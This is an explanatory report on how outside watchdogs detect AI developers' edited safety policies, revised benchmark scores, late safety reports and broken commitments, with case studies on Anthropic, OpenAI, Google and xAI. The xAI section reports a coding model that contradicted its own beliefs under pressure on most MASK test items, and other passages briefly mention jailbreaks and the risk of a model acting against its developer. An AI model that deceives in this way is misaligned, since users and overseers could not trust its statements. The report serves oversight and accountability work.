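On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Opus 4, Anthropic edited the same policy. ASL-3 requires a developer to protect a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Under the old text, the protection had to withstand theft by Anthropic's own employees. The new text excluded theft by employees with any access to "systems that process model weights", whom Anthropic called sophisticated insiders.

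Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, publicly criticised the change on 23 May, the day after the release. Anthropic lists updates to the RSP on its website and links to a marked-up comparison, so finding the change didn't require a saved copy of the old version. Greenblatt praised the company for this record and for applying the ASL-3 protections at all, and he thought most other developers had worse safety policies.

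Anthropic considered the change minor. At ASL-3, it was concerned with two dangers: models that help amateurs make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and models that can do all the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher. It argued that theft adds little to the danger of amateurs making weapons, and that the danger from automated research doesn't depend on theft.

Greenblatt disagreed on both points. Thieves might steal a valuable model for reasons unrelated to weapons, and amateurs could then get hold of a circulating copy. A model that does a researcher's work could also greatly speed up AI development at a less careful company or for a hostile government. ASL-3 security has to be good enough for every model between the ASL-3 and ASL-4 thresholds, including models considerably more capable than Opus 4.

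How much the exception weakened the standard depends on how many employees it covers, which Anthropic hasn't disclosed. It covers few people if "systems that process model weights" means a handful of tightly controlled machines. Greenblatt guessed that it covers everyone who can work with the weights other than through a locked-down interface, which might include a large share of the technical staff. In that case, the exception would also weaken protection against outsiders, because criminal groups often break in by taking over an employee's account. On its hub, Anthropic describes two-party controls on its models, which should make it harder for one person to act alone.

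The timing also raised the question of whether Anthropic had been following its own policy. The RSP required ASL-3 security as soon as the company could not rule out that a model had reached ASL-3. If Anthropic came to that conclusion about Opus 4 in early May, with security that met the new standard but not the old one, it would have been in breach until it changed the text on 14 May. Greenblatt said he couldn't show this. Anthropic might, for example, have used temporary measures that met the old standard but cost too much to keep up. Outsiders could not tell which explanation was true from the marked-up comparison or any other source available to them, since the comparison shows only the wording before and after.

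One commenter defended late changes in general. A developer may understand a risk much better just before it has to apply a rule than it did a year earlier, and may honestly conclude that a lower standard is enough. Outsiders would see the same pattern if the developer merely wanted to release its model. The commenter thought this was a good reason to want something stronger than voluntary policies, but didn't think people should treat a voluntary policy as already binding. In the commenter's view, its value was in showing how a company was thinking at the time.

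Greenblatt answered that a policy gives outsiders a chance to object before the company acts on it, and that a change in the last week before then takes that chance away. He accepted that a reasonable company might sometimes need to make such a late change, but thought people should regard it as bad by default, especially without a satisfying explanation. The commenter had some sympathy with this and proposed a public comment period, even a short one, before a change takes effect.

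By the definitions used here, the change was announced, though Greenblatt called it quiet. Anthropic published the new wording, the old wording and its reasons before it relied on the new standard, as the Seoul signatories promised to do. Greenblatt's objection that eight days is too short still stands, since the Seoul commitments contain no notice period.

### GPT-6 Astra's test scores

OpenAI changed GPT-6 Astra's scores in the blog post that announced the model. Forlini (2026) reconstructed the changes for Fortune in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, which doesn't describe a change to the system card. OpenAI published the post shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time on 3 September, withdrew it, and republished it later that afternoon with different numbers. The Internet Archive had saved the first version at 2:23 p.m. and took several more snapshots before the numbers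 changed. Fortune also had a draft that OpenAI had sent to the press in advance.

| Published score | First version | After republication | Evening of 4 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, GPT-6 Astra | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Hallucination rate, GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 97.6% | 97.6% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
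| FrontierMath Tier 4, GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| ExploitBench (OpenAI's internal version), GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5%, under review |

The hallucination rate measures how often a model makes things up, so lower is better. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, and ExploitBench tests hacking ability. GPT-5.6 Sol was OpenAI's previous model and Claude Fable 5.1 was Anthropic's latest.

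Some of the edits made Astra look better. Its lead over Fable 5.1 in mathematics rose from 9.8 points to 19.6, although its own score stayed the same, and then fell to 14.6 by the next evening. Other edits helped the models it was compared with. On HealthBench Professional, a medical test, OpenAI raised Fable 5.1's score from 56.6% to 58.1% and that of another Anthropic model, Opus 5, from 54.5% to 56.4%. It also raised the ExploitBench score of GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model. If OpenAI was trying to favour its new model, it did so inconsistently, and it had reversed the most favourable edit by the time Fortune published.

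An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points, depending on the model version, the software around it and the run, and that the company had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of how the available models perform. OpenAI was considering going back to 5.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitBench because the 11.5% came from a reasoning level that customers couldn't buy. It first blamed the post's withdrawal on a bug in its publishing system, then on an internet outage, and finally said the reason was unrelated to the scores but could not be disclosed.

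Noise of a few points could explain the rise in Astra's coding score from 57.7% to 57.9%, but not the fall of almost ten points for Fable 5.1. OpenAI usually takes rivals' scores from published leaderboards, so that fall may have come from a copying error or a switch to a different figure. The hallucination rate changed by only 2.2 points, but that is about half of the original 4.2%. If the noise really is a few points, the test can't be used to distinguish a model that hallucinates 2% of the time from one that does so 4% of the time, and OpenAI could have printed the uncertainty next to the number.

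Readers couldn't easily check the hallucination figure. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Fortune that Astra's system card gives barely any detail about the test, not even the number of questions. They suspected "benchmaxxing", the practice of rerunning tests under different conditions to get the best score. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads evaluation research at the data company Snorkel AI, was less surprised, because the model version, its settings and the grading often change in the last days before a launch. He wanted developers to say what changed in the test whenever they revise a score.

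After republication, OpenAI moved the hallucination rates back up and changed the mathematics scores again. It appears not to have disclosed these edits to the live page. OpenAI described adjustments between draft and final version as normal, and it could argue that the 2:23 p.m. version was a draft posted too early, but that would excuse only the differences between the first post and the republished one. OpenAI does better with its GPT-5.6 system card, where it dates additions in the text. A similar line under the Astra table would have shown readers which numbers OpenAI had replaced.

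### How common such changes are

These four cases were found in different ways, but in each, an older text survived outside the current page. The White House had its own copy of the commitments Anthropic deleted, Anthropic kept its old policies online, and the Internet Archive had OpenAI's first post.

A change can be found only if someone kept the earlier text, so the four known cases are a minimum, and the true rate is largely unknown. The count is also a poor way to compare companies. Anthropic accounts for three of the four, perhaps because it changes its promises more often than others do. But it has also published more promises than many developers, and it keeps old versions and marked-up comparisons that make changes easy for critics to find. This is largely why the loosened security standard came to public attention within nine days. A developer that overwrites its framework and keeps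 no history might make the same change without anyone noticing.

Known cases are also unusually serious or embarrassing. The missing ASL-4 definition became news when Anthropic released a model that it treated as ASL-3, and Astra's scores changed on the day when the most reporters were reading them. Outsiders are much less likely to catch a changed test result in the card of a six-month-old model.

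A better estimate would need at least two groups that watch the same documents independently. Suppose one group finds 12 undisclosed changes in a year, another finds 10, and 6 changes are on both lists. The second group caught half of the changes that the first one found, so it probably catches about half of all changes, and its 10 suggest a total of around 20. Biologists use this method to estimate animal populations. Here it would tend to underestimate the total, because both groups would notice the conspicuous edits and miss the same obscure ones. Both groups would also have to publish the list of documents they watch and every change they find, however minor.

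## How do outsiders find missing reports and broken commitments?

Outsiders have to compare what a developer said it would do with what it did. The developer may never publish a report it owed, publish it weeks late, or release a model that its own safety framework rules out. Saved copies and diffs are little help in these cases because the text hasn't changed.

### Turning a promise into a test

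Outsiders can test a promise once they split it into a trigger (the event that starts the obligation), a duty (what the company must then do) and a deadline. The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework is easy to test because it had a fixed date and required a public document. Promises about particular models are harder to test. The table shows four such promises, from Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) and version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

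| Developer | Trigger | Duty | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | A later version of a model has "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance" | Carry out a further risk assessment | None stated |
| xAI | It deploys a system | Keep the system's dishonesty rate on MASK, a lying test, below 1 in 2 | From deployment onwards |
| Anthropic (public models) | It publicly deploys a model that it determines is significantly more capable than those in its last Risk Report | Publish a discussion of how the model changes the report's analysis | On deployment |
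| Anthropic (internal models) | It determines that a model in internal use poses significant risks beyond those of its public models | Publish the same kind of discussion | 30 days after the determination |

Outsiders can see two problems before they look at a model. Google has to assess the risk, but it could do so without publishing anything. Both of Anthropic's triggers depend on what Anthropic "determines", which outsiders can't observe.

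Outsiders then use public evidence to work out when the trigger occurred. Launch posts and leaderboards show when customers got a model and how much better it was than the last one. Business partners sometimes mention in testimonials how long they have been using a model. A score verified by a third party is better evidence of a jump in ability than one the developer measured itself.

Then the outsider looks for the document, which can be in several places. Google keeps a full list of model cards on its DeepMind site, according to its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), but it has also published safety results separately, as in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). If the outsider saves a dated copy of each page searched, they can later show that the report was late.

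Outsiders can usually tell when a developer has failed to publish test results, but not whether it failed to run the tests, which is a different fault. Asking the developer may reveal tests that it ran and kept private.

Developers often reply that they owed nothing because their promise means something narrower than the critic thought. It helps to ask whether the company stated this narrower reading before anyone complained, and whether the promise would still require anything under that reading.

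### Gemini 3 Deep Think

Deep Think is a mode in which Google's Gemini models use much more computation on hard problems. On 12 February 2026, Google released an upgraded version to subscribers of its Ultra plan and to selected researchers and businesses. Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* announcement reports a score of 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, verified the result.

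Gallagher compares the upgraded Deep Think's 84.6% with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, whose safety Google reported on in November 2025. The comparison overstates what the upgrade added, because an earlier preview of Deep Think had already scored 45.1%, at about a hundred times the cost of Gemini 3 Pro, as Mowshowitz noted in *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*. But 84.6% is nearly double the preview's score. In ordinary English that is surely a "material increase in performance", so the trigger in Google's framework appears to have been met.

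Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* describes how the company obtained its benchmark scores, but Google published no safety results with the release. The Midas Project asked whether Google had done any new risk evaluations. A Google spokesperson answered that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the evaluations of that model applied. When the group followed up, the spokesperson added that Google had run further safety evaluations and that these confirmed Deep Think was safe to launch.

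A week later, on 19 February, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card and a score of 77.1% on ARC-AGI-2. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that, according to Google, the new model's "upgraded core intelligence" had debuted the week before in Deep Think. Gallagher inferred that Deep Think had been running on an entirely new model, which customers had used for seven days while Google pointed to tests of its predecessor. Mowshowitz reached the same conclusion in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, and wrote that Google had corrected its first statement. Google now said that the upgrade did not trigger the framework's requirements, but that the company had done extra testing anyway and would share the results shortly.

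The public evidence shows that Google released a much stronger system, published no safety results for it at launch, and gave an explanation that it later corrected. Google's own description of the new model strongly supports the inference that this system was Gemini 3.1 Pro. Nobody has shown that Google skipped the risk assessment. Google claims it ran additional tests before launch, but outsiders don't know what they were.

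Google may also have followed the letter of its framework, which doesn't require it to publish assessments. In the disclosure section, Google aims to inform only government authorities, and only when a model reaches a critical capability level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. The White House commitment to report on every significant new model is a better basis for complaint. Whether Google broke that commitment depends largely on whether Deep Think was a new model or a new way of running an old one, so the accuracy of Google's first answer matters.

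The eventual results weren't alarming. According to Mowshowitz, Google reported in its summary that Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached several alert thresholds, all of which Gemini 3 Pro had already reached. Google also concluded that Deep Think was no more dangerous than 3.1 Pro after accounting for its extra cost. Mowshowitz was glad that the tests had been done, but thought a quick summary was unacceptable for a model that might be the best in the world.

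Noam Brown of OpenAI defended Google while people still believed that Deep Think was only a better way of running Gemini 3 Pro. He argued that a model's ability now depends on how much computation it uses for each answer, and that anyone willing to build the necessary software could already get more out of existing models than Deep Think offered. He wanted developers to test what a model can do with, say, $1,000 of computation. If they did, releasing a mode like Deep Think would change little about safety. Mowshowitz thought that if users could build software as good as Google's, Google should have tested Gemini 3 Pro with such software from the start, and that if they couldn't, the new system needed its own tests.

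Google revised the clause on 17 April 2026. The September version required a new assessment after any material increase in performance, because such an increase might undermine the earlier case for accepting the risk. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires one only if Google also believes that the increase could materially undermine that case. Google can therefore agree with a critic that an increase was material and still not have to do a new assessment. A new footnote also lets Google skip the assessment for some low-risk releases, such as those to a small number of trusted testers. However, Google moved closer to Brown's position in one respect, by adding computation at the time of use to the factors it tries to account for in its tests.

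### xAI and the MASK limit

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had a limit with a number in it, which leaves much less to argue about. Its first draft framework, from February 2025, consisted largely of placeholders, as Gallagher describes it. The fuller version is dated 20 August 2025, more than six months after the Seoul deadline.

MASK tests whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. The tester asks the model a question neutrally to find out what it believes, then asks again in a situation that gives it a reason to lie. xAI counts the share of questions on which the model holds a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it. Its framework requires this share to be "less than 1 out of 2" as a condition of deployment.

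xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) is dated 26 August, six days after the framework. The card covers a model for writing software, and gives its dishonesty rate on MASK as 71.9%. Finding the breach took no special tools, only someone who had read both documents. AI Lab Watch pointed it out, and The Information reported it in the week that California's governor signed SB 53. Stein-Perlman told the outlet that xAI was violating its policy and "trying to do so quietly". The figure was in a table that anyone could read, but xAI didn't mention anywhere in the card that it had a limit or that the model was over it.

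xAI's defence, in the card, is that the model is meant for coding and that the company doesn't expect people to use it widely as a general assistant, so the results "do not currently pose serious concerns". Gallagher takes this as a claim that the threshold didn't apply, which goes further than anything xAI wrote. The defence also sits badly with an earlier page of the same card, where xAI acknowledges that the model can serve as a general-purpose chat model and gives this as its reason for running the tests. Gallagher adds that losing control of a model is arguably a greater risk when it acts by itself, as coding agents do.

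xAI had a better argument available. In the last section of its framework it allows that, for a particular type of release, the expected benefits might outweigh the risks that a benchmark has identified. It also lists MASK among benchmarks that it "may use". If those clauses override the limit whenever xAI likes, though, the limit doesn't restrain anything. The example that xAI gives is a model with hacking skills released to trusted parties because it would help defenders more than attackers, whereas it offered Grok Code Fast 1 to customers through its own platform and other companies. Nor did it cite the exception in the card. On the ordinary reading, xAI broke its own rule within about a week.

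This is weaker evidence that the model was dangerous. Stein-Perlman had already criticised the limit in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, arguing that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system acts against human interests on a large scale. He added that xAI had not replied to his criticism. Even outsiders who think the limit is a poor one can learn from the episode how firmly xAI keeps to its limits.

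Results from someone other than the developer are also useful. In the card, xAI reports that Grok Code Fast 1 answered none of a set of harmful requests, even when testers used jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards). Microsoft's *Grok Code Fast 1* page, written for its cloud customers, reports a higher risk of successful jailbreaks than for the other models Microsoft evaluated and offered directly. The companies may well have used different prompts, so both reports could be accurate.

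xAI's later models came closer to the limit:

- Grok 4 Fast had a dishonesty rate of 47% when it reasoned before answering and 63% when it didn't, according to Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*. In its framework, xAI doesn't specify which mode has to meet the limit.
- For Grok 4.1 Thinking, Gallagher gives an "honesty rate of 49%", which would put the model just over the limit. She probably meant the dishonesty rate. LLM Stats' *MASK* leaderboard gives the model a score of 51%, which fits a dishonesty rate of 49%, one point under.
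- In xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* the relevant section is called "MASK-Rectified". If xAI has corrected faults in the test, that may be an improvement, but a score on the new version can't be compared with the old limit until someone works out how the change affects scores.

Critics also need to use the framework that was in force when a model came out. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), written to comply with SB 53, is dated 31 December, the day before the law took effect.

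### When did Anthropic owe a report on Claude Mythos Preview?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* explains that the company decided against general release because of the model's large increase in capabilities. Anthropic instead gave the model to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Also on 7 April, it published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), about the risk that the model would act against its developer's intentions.

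A forum post, *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, accepts that this was the discussion the RSP called for but argues that it probably came too late. The post checks Anthropic against both of its duties in the table above.

The stronger argument is about whether public deployment began before the April announcement. In that announcement, Anthropic wrote that many of its partners had "already been using Claude Mythos Preview for several weeks". The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and Microsoft, and Anthropic had extended access to more than 40 other organisations. In the system card, Anthropic explained its report by quoting the duty that applies when it releases a significantly more capable model. If limited access for outside organisations was a public deployment in April, the author saw no principled reason why the launch partners'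 access some weeks earlier wasn't one too.

Commenters disagreed about the meaning of "public deployment". One thought the natural test is whether the general public can use the model. By that test, Mythos Preview had never been publicly deployed, and the passage in the system card might be left over from an earlier card or from a time when Anthropic planned a general release. This reading is reasonable, but it leaves a gap in the RSP, which has rules for models used inside Anthropic and for models open to the public, but none for a model that only selected outside organisations can use. Another commenter had lost patience with this kind of defence and wanted Anthropic to stop making ambiguous commitments if it didn't want to be held to them.

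The argument about internal use depends on the dates. Anthropic made the model available to its staff on 24 February, the day RSP 3.0 took effect. If it determined that day that the model was covered, the 30 days ended on 25 March, counting the first day. Publication on 7 April met the deadline only if Anthropic made the determination on 9 March or later, or never had to make one. The RSP sets no date by which the company must decide, so Anthropic could postpone the deadline by postponing the decision.

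It is also unclear whether the rule covered the model. The rule concerns "significant risks above and beyond those posed by our public models", and Anthropic judged the overall risk from misalignment to be "very low, but higher than for previous models". A very low risk may not be significant, but an increase over earlier models might be. The author asked Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, whose answer leaned towards a violation. The author was not persuaded and called this part of the case "iffy".

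Anthropic doesn't appear to have replied publicly to the post. It revised the Alignment Risk Update on 10 April, and the changelog lists clarifications about the risks and the testing but nothing about the timing. Anthropic was probably late, judging by how its own system card uses "public deployment". Outsiders can't tell whether it met the internal deadline without knowing when it made its decision. The post's author thought the matter was trivial for catastrophic risk, except as a sign of whether Anthropic can follow a checklist.

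### Late and absent reports in 2025 and 2026

Other developers have released models before the safety report, or without one:

- **Early 2025:** OpenAI published the system card for Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, weeks after releasing the tool, according to Fortune (2025).
- **25 March 2025:** Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public with no model card, and there was still none on 9 April. It called the release "experimental", as PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* recounts.
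- **July 2025:** xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report and did not answer questions about one from Fortune (2025). xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August.
- **12 February 2026:** Google released the upgraded Deep Think a week before the Gemini 3.1 Pro card.
- **5 March 2026:** OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro with no system card of its own, though it published one for GPT-5.4 Thinking. *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* traces the same practice through GPT-5.2 Pro and back to at least o3-pro.

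The list is probably incomplete, because people look for reports on famous models and may not notice when a minor model has none. It also mixes different faults. Grok 4 had no published safety report for more than a month, while OpenAI had published one on a model closely related to GPT-5.4 Pro.

OpenAI explained its general approach to Pro models in the GPT-5 card. It described the pro version as the same model with a setting that runs more computation in parallel, and treated the ordinary version's results as strong proxies. It made an exception for biology and ran those tests on the pro version too, because GPT-5 was close to the "High" threshold and extra computation can raise scores. That exception is a good reason to want an explicit statement for each later Pro model, since without one outsiders can't tell whether the same tests were unnecessary or just unpublished.

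### Why the wording decides most disputes

In nearly all of these cases, both sides agree on what the company did but disagree about how to interpret the wording of its promise. Anthropic's timing depends on the meaning of "public deployment" and "significant". Google's duties depend on whether Deep Think was a "new model" and whether its gain was "material". OpenAI defended GPT-5.3-Codex by arguing that the wording of its framework was ambiguous. In each case, the developer wrote the promise and also decides, at least at first, what it means.

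There is a decent case for the developers' readings. They wrote many of these rules before the products existed, and a rule for "new models" is hard to apply when one set of weights can run at a dozen levels of effort. If every setting needed a full report, staff would spend weeks repeating tests with nearly identical results, and might have less time for more important tests. Google's September 2025 framework already allowed it not to repeat steps if an earlier assessment was still appropriate. Early access for a few partners can also make a release safer, because they may find faults while few people are exposed to them. If a developer had to publish a full risk discussion before giving any outside tester access, it would have a reason to admit fewer testers or admit them later.

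These arguments are strongest for OpenAI's Pro models and the early release of Mythos Preview. They help Google less, because its first answer relied on a description of Deep Think that the company had to correct. They hardly help xAI, which exceeded a numerical limit it had set for itself.

A developer that relies on an older report can save outsiders from having to ask about it by stating in the launch post which report it is relying on, whether the underlying model is the same, and why it considers the old results good enough. This would take one paragraph and wouldn't delay the launch. If Google had included such a paragraph on 12 February, readers could have checked its account of Deep Think against the Gemini 3.1 Pro release a week later without needing a spokesperson's reply.

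## What pressure can a watchdog group apply?

A watchdog group can ask a developer to publish safety information, but can't force it to. If asking fails, the group can try to convince people who matter more to the company, such as reporters, legislators, investors or the company's own staff. The group has no right to see internal test results, and it can't impose a fine or hold up a release.

### The means and their costs

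The easiest way to start is to ask the developer privately. An email to the press office, or to the people who wrote the document, takes an hour's work and some waiting. Many groups ask privately first because they may have overlooked something, and a false accusation is hard to take back. Staff who think a group treated them fairly are also more likely to answer its next question.

Asking privately has drawbacks, though. If the developer quietly fixes the document, customers who relied on the old version may never hear about it. The developer can also promise something soon and let weeks pass, although a deadline in the first email helps with this. Over time, a group that depends on friendly answers may start to hold back criticism to keep getting them.

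The next step is to publish the finding with its evidence. This mostly reaches people who already follow the subject, but reporters and legislators' staff can reuse the material. The largest example is The OpenAI Files, which the Midas Project released in June 2025 with the Tech Oversight Project, a group that campaigns to regulate large technology companies. The Tech Oversight Project's *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises* (2025) describes evidence from more than 200 sources, including testimony from dozens of former employees. The subjects include broken safety commitments, agreements that stopped departing staff from criticising the company, and board members' conflicts of interest. A report like this takes a lot of work, and its damaging claims about named people carry legal risk.

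Press coverage reaches far more people, but the group gives up control of the story. An editor will probably accept a story about a missing report on a famous model but turn down one about a weakened footnote.

An open letter adds its signatories' standing to the group's demands. It costs little money but needs many volunteers, and because dozens of signatories have to accept the wording, the demands tend to be moderate. A protest reaches the developer's staff directly and gives the press something to photograph, but it also helps the company dismiss the group's careful reading of documents as activism.

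Briefing legislators may achieve the most, because they can eventually compel a developer to act, but it is slow and requires people who know how to draft a law. Encode, an AI safety nonprofit, sponsored SB 53, which means it backed and helped promote the bill from outside the legislature. A group can complain to a regulator only if the developer may have broken a law, and breaking a voluntary promise isn't always illegal. The San Francisco Foundation, a charity, led a petition asking California's attorney general to block OpenAI's restructuring from a nonprofit into a more conventional company. The petition had a legal basis because the attorney general supervises charities in the state.

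Groups can also appeal to people the developer needs, such as customers, investors and employees. A business customer could refuse to sign a contract until it sees a system card, and an investor could ask about a missing one. Some groups publish rankings, which make it easier for both to compare companies. Groups need few resources to make these appeals, but people may have to sacrifice a lot to act on them. A customer may have to give up the best model, and an employee who complains in public may lose their job. Employees can still be receptive, since they often know whether the criticism is fair.

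### Gemini 2.5 Pro: the missing model card

The campaign over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro used several of these methods in turn. Google released the model on 25 March 2025, claimed that it beat rival systems by "meaningful margins", and published no model card. Within days, Google had given the model to all its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions, according to TIME.

Reporters were the first to ask Google about the missing report. On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model internally before release and that a report was "forthcoming". Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, also asked whether Google had submitted the model to the British or American government's AI safety institute. Google didn't answer, although it had given the British institute earlier Gemini models. On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, Google's head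 of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the company would publish a model card when the model left its experimental stage. Google still hadn't published the card when Fortune's article appeared on 9 April.

Google published its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April, 22 days after the model's release. The card is about seven pages long, and much of it covers benchmark scores and training. The safety results are in a short table comparing the model with the older Gemini 1.5 Pro. One result is that the new model's rate of breaking Google's text safety policies was 3.6 percentage points lower. Google listed dangerous capability tests among the types of testing it had done but gave no results from them, and it didn't mention outside testers. It promised a separate report on dangerous capabilities "coming soon".

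Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the card "meager". He suspected that Google had either released the model before finishing the safety tests or adopted a new policy of withholding results until a model reached all users. Google told Kahn and Nolan (2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*) that any suggestion it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate", and that a detailed technical report would follow once the final version was fully available.

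Google published the dangerous-capability results on 28 April, when it expanded the card to 17 pages. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), updated again on 9 May to cover a newer version, reports that the model reached none of Google's danger thresholds. The model did reach a lower alert threshold for cybersecurity, which Google uses as an early warning. In response, Google planned to test models more often and speed up its safeguards. The card now mentioned "third party external testers" but didn't name them.

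The April and May cards also differ in smaller ways. For the original March version, the reported reduction in text safety violations rose from 3.6 points to 7.0, while the improvement in following instructions fell from 12.6 points to 4.3. Google said it had improved its tests and that the new figures weren't comparable with the old ones.

Google made another edit without explanation. In April, it wrote that it ran a range of evaluations "prior to release", including the dangerous-capability tests. By 9 May, it had removed "prior to release" from that sentence and moved the dangerous-capability tests to their own section, where it wrote that its tests of Gemini 2.0 had given it confidence that 2.5 was unlikely to reach the thresholds. This may have been ordinary rewriting, but Bankston had asked whether the tests came before the release, and the edit made the answer less clear.

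### The protest and the letter

PauseAI, a campaign group that wants to halt development of the most advanced AI, took up the case in June. It called a protest outside Google DeepMind's London office for 30 June and expected more than 100 people. PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest* (2025) lists three demands, which the group repeated two months later in an open letter to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive. Joseph Miller, director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that the group was also worried about other companies' conduct but focused on Google because DeepMind was nearby.

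PauseAI gathered signatures for its *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) by having volunteers email their members of parliament. When the group released the letter on 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians had signed, including Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, and the Bishop of Oxford. The letter now has 63 names, some from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The signatories called Google's release of the model "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public" and rejected the label "experimental" for a model that anyone could use.

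A Google DeepMind spokesperson replied that the company was fulfilling its commitments, including those from Seoul, and that its safety checks involved the UK AI Security Institute and other outside testers. Google also told TIME that these testers included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. It had not told Fortune which testers it used when Fortune reported on the model in April. The UK institute received the model only after its public release, so the institute's tests can't have informed the release decision.

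| Demand | What Google had done before the letter | What Google did in reply or afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Treat a model as deployed once the public can use it | Released the model as "experimental", with no card | Linked its early-warning tests for Gemini 3 Pro to a new model's "first external deployment" |
| Publish a timeline for safety reports on all future models | Promised one technical report per model family, after full release | Reported on Gemini 3 Pro's safety in the month it came out, then released the upgraded Deep Think in February 2026 without safety results |
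| Name the governments and outside groups that test each model, with dates | Mentioned unnamed external testers | Named the UK institute and three testers to TIME, and the same three testers for Gemini 3 in December |

Most of the documents can't be credited to the letter, because Google published the model card, the dangerous-capability results and, in late June, a longer technical report before the parliamentarians went public. PauseAI credits outside pressure for the first card, and press questions may well have led Google to publish it sooner, since Doshi had tied its release to a later launch. But Google promised the dangerous-capability report in that card, before anyone had read and criticised the card.

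The clearest result of the letter from 60 politicians is that Google named its testers, which it did when TIME was covering the letter. Reporters had asked about government testing in April and got no answer. According to PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, no technical report up to June named a tester or stated whether governments were involved.

Google's later reporting was also better. In November 2025, it described what outside testers had found in Gemini 3 Pro, including a "moderate" potential for misuse in radiological and nuclear matters. The testers had worked on a similar earlier version, which suggests that at least some had access before the release. Google didn't name them in the sections on their findings, but in December it named Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode (Google DeepMind, 2025). The *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (Google DeepMind, 2025)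 also states that it has more essential information than earlier cards. The campaign may have contributed to these improvements, but Google had also revised its safety framework in September, and European rules for large AI models had begun to apply in August.

Some people who worry about AI risk disliked the letter's demands. They argued that public release is the wrong moment to insist on a report, because a dangerous model may already have done harm inside the company that built it. Google had promised to assess risks before deployment, and the letter's defenders replied that the timing mattered mainly because a report a month late suggested it had not finished doing so. This is the stronger version of the complaint, but it is harder to check, because outsiders could confirm that the card was missing but couldn't see the tests.

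### OpenAI's subpoenas

Developers can also put pressure on their critics. In August 2025 OpenAI served subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents or testimony, on nonprofits that had criticised it. The subpoenas were part of its lawsuit with Elon Musk, a co-founder who had challenged the company's restructuring. In American federal courts, a lawyer for either side can issue a subpoena to someone outside the case without a judge's approval. If the recipient objects, the side that wants the documents has to ask a judge to enforce the demand.

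On the evening of 19 August, a man brought a subpoena from OpenAI to the home of Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) reports that Johnston was then the group's only employee. *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that Encode also received a subpoena, and that its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, received another addressed to him personally. Calvin described the experience on X in October, and the post spread widely. At least seven nonprofits reported receiving subpoenas, according to Particle News' summary of press coverage, *OpenAI's subpoenas draw backlash from nonprofits in Musk lawsuit*. Six had no part in the Musk lawsuit, and the seventh had only filed a brief in support.

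OpenAI wanted to know who funded the groups and whether they had dealt with Musk, Meta or Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports a much broader demand to the Midas Project, for all of its communications with journalists, lawmakers, former OpenAI employees and other advocacy groups. Johnston later said the demand also covered communications with congressional offices and potential investors.

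Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company issued the subpoenas because several groups had begun campaigning against the restructuring after Musk challenged it, and OpenAI wanted to know whether they had coordinated with him and who paid for their campaigns. He described the subpoenas as routine and said that having a sheriff deliver them was standard. He also denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53, saying it had only commented on how the bill should fit with other standards.

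It was reasonable for OpenAI to ask about Musk. If he had secretly paid for the campaigns, OpenAI would have wanted to show the court, and it had the strongest grounds for questioning the group that had filed a brief. But Johnston pointed out that OpenAI could have just asked him whether Musk funded his group, and he would have answered "man I wish". A list of donors would have answered the question, so OpenAI didn't need his correspondence with reporters. Mowshowitz wrote in *OpenAI #15* that he first thought the demands covered only the supposed links with Musk and Zuckerberg, which he was certain didn't exist, and that he became much more critical when he learned how far they went.

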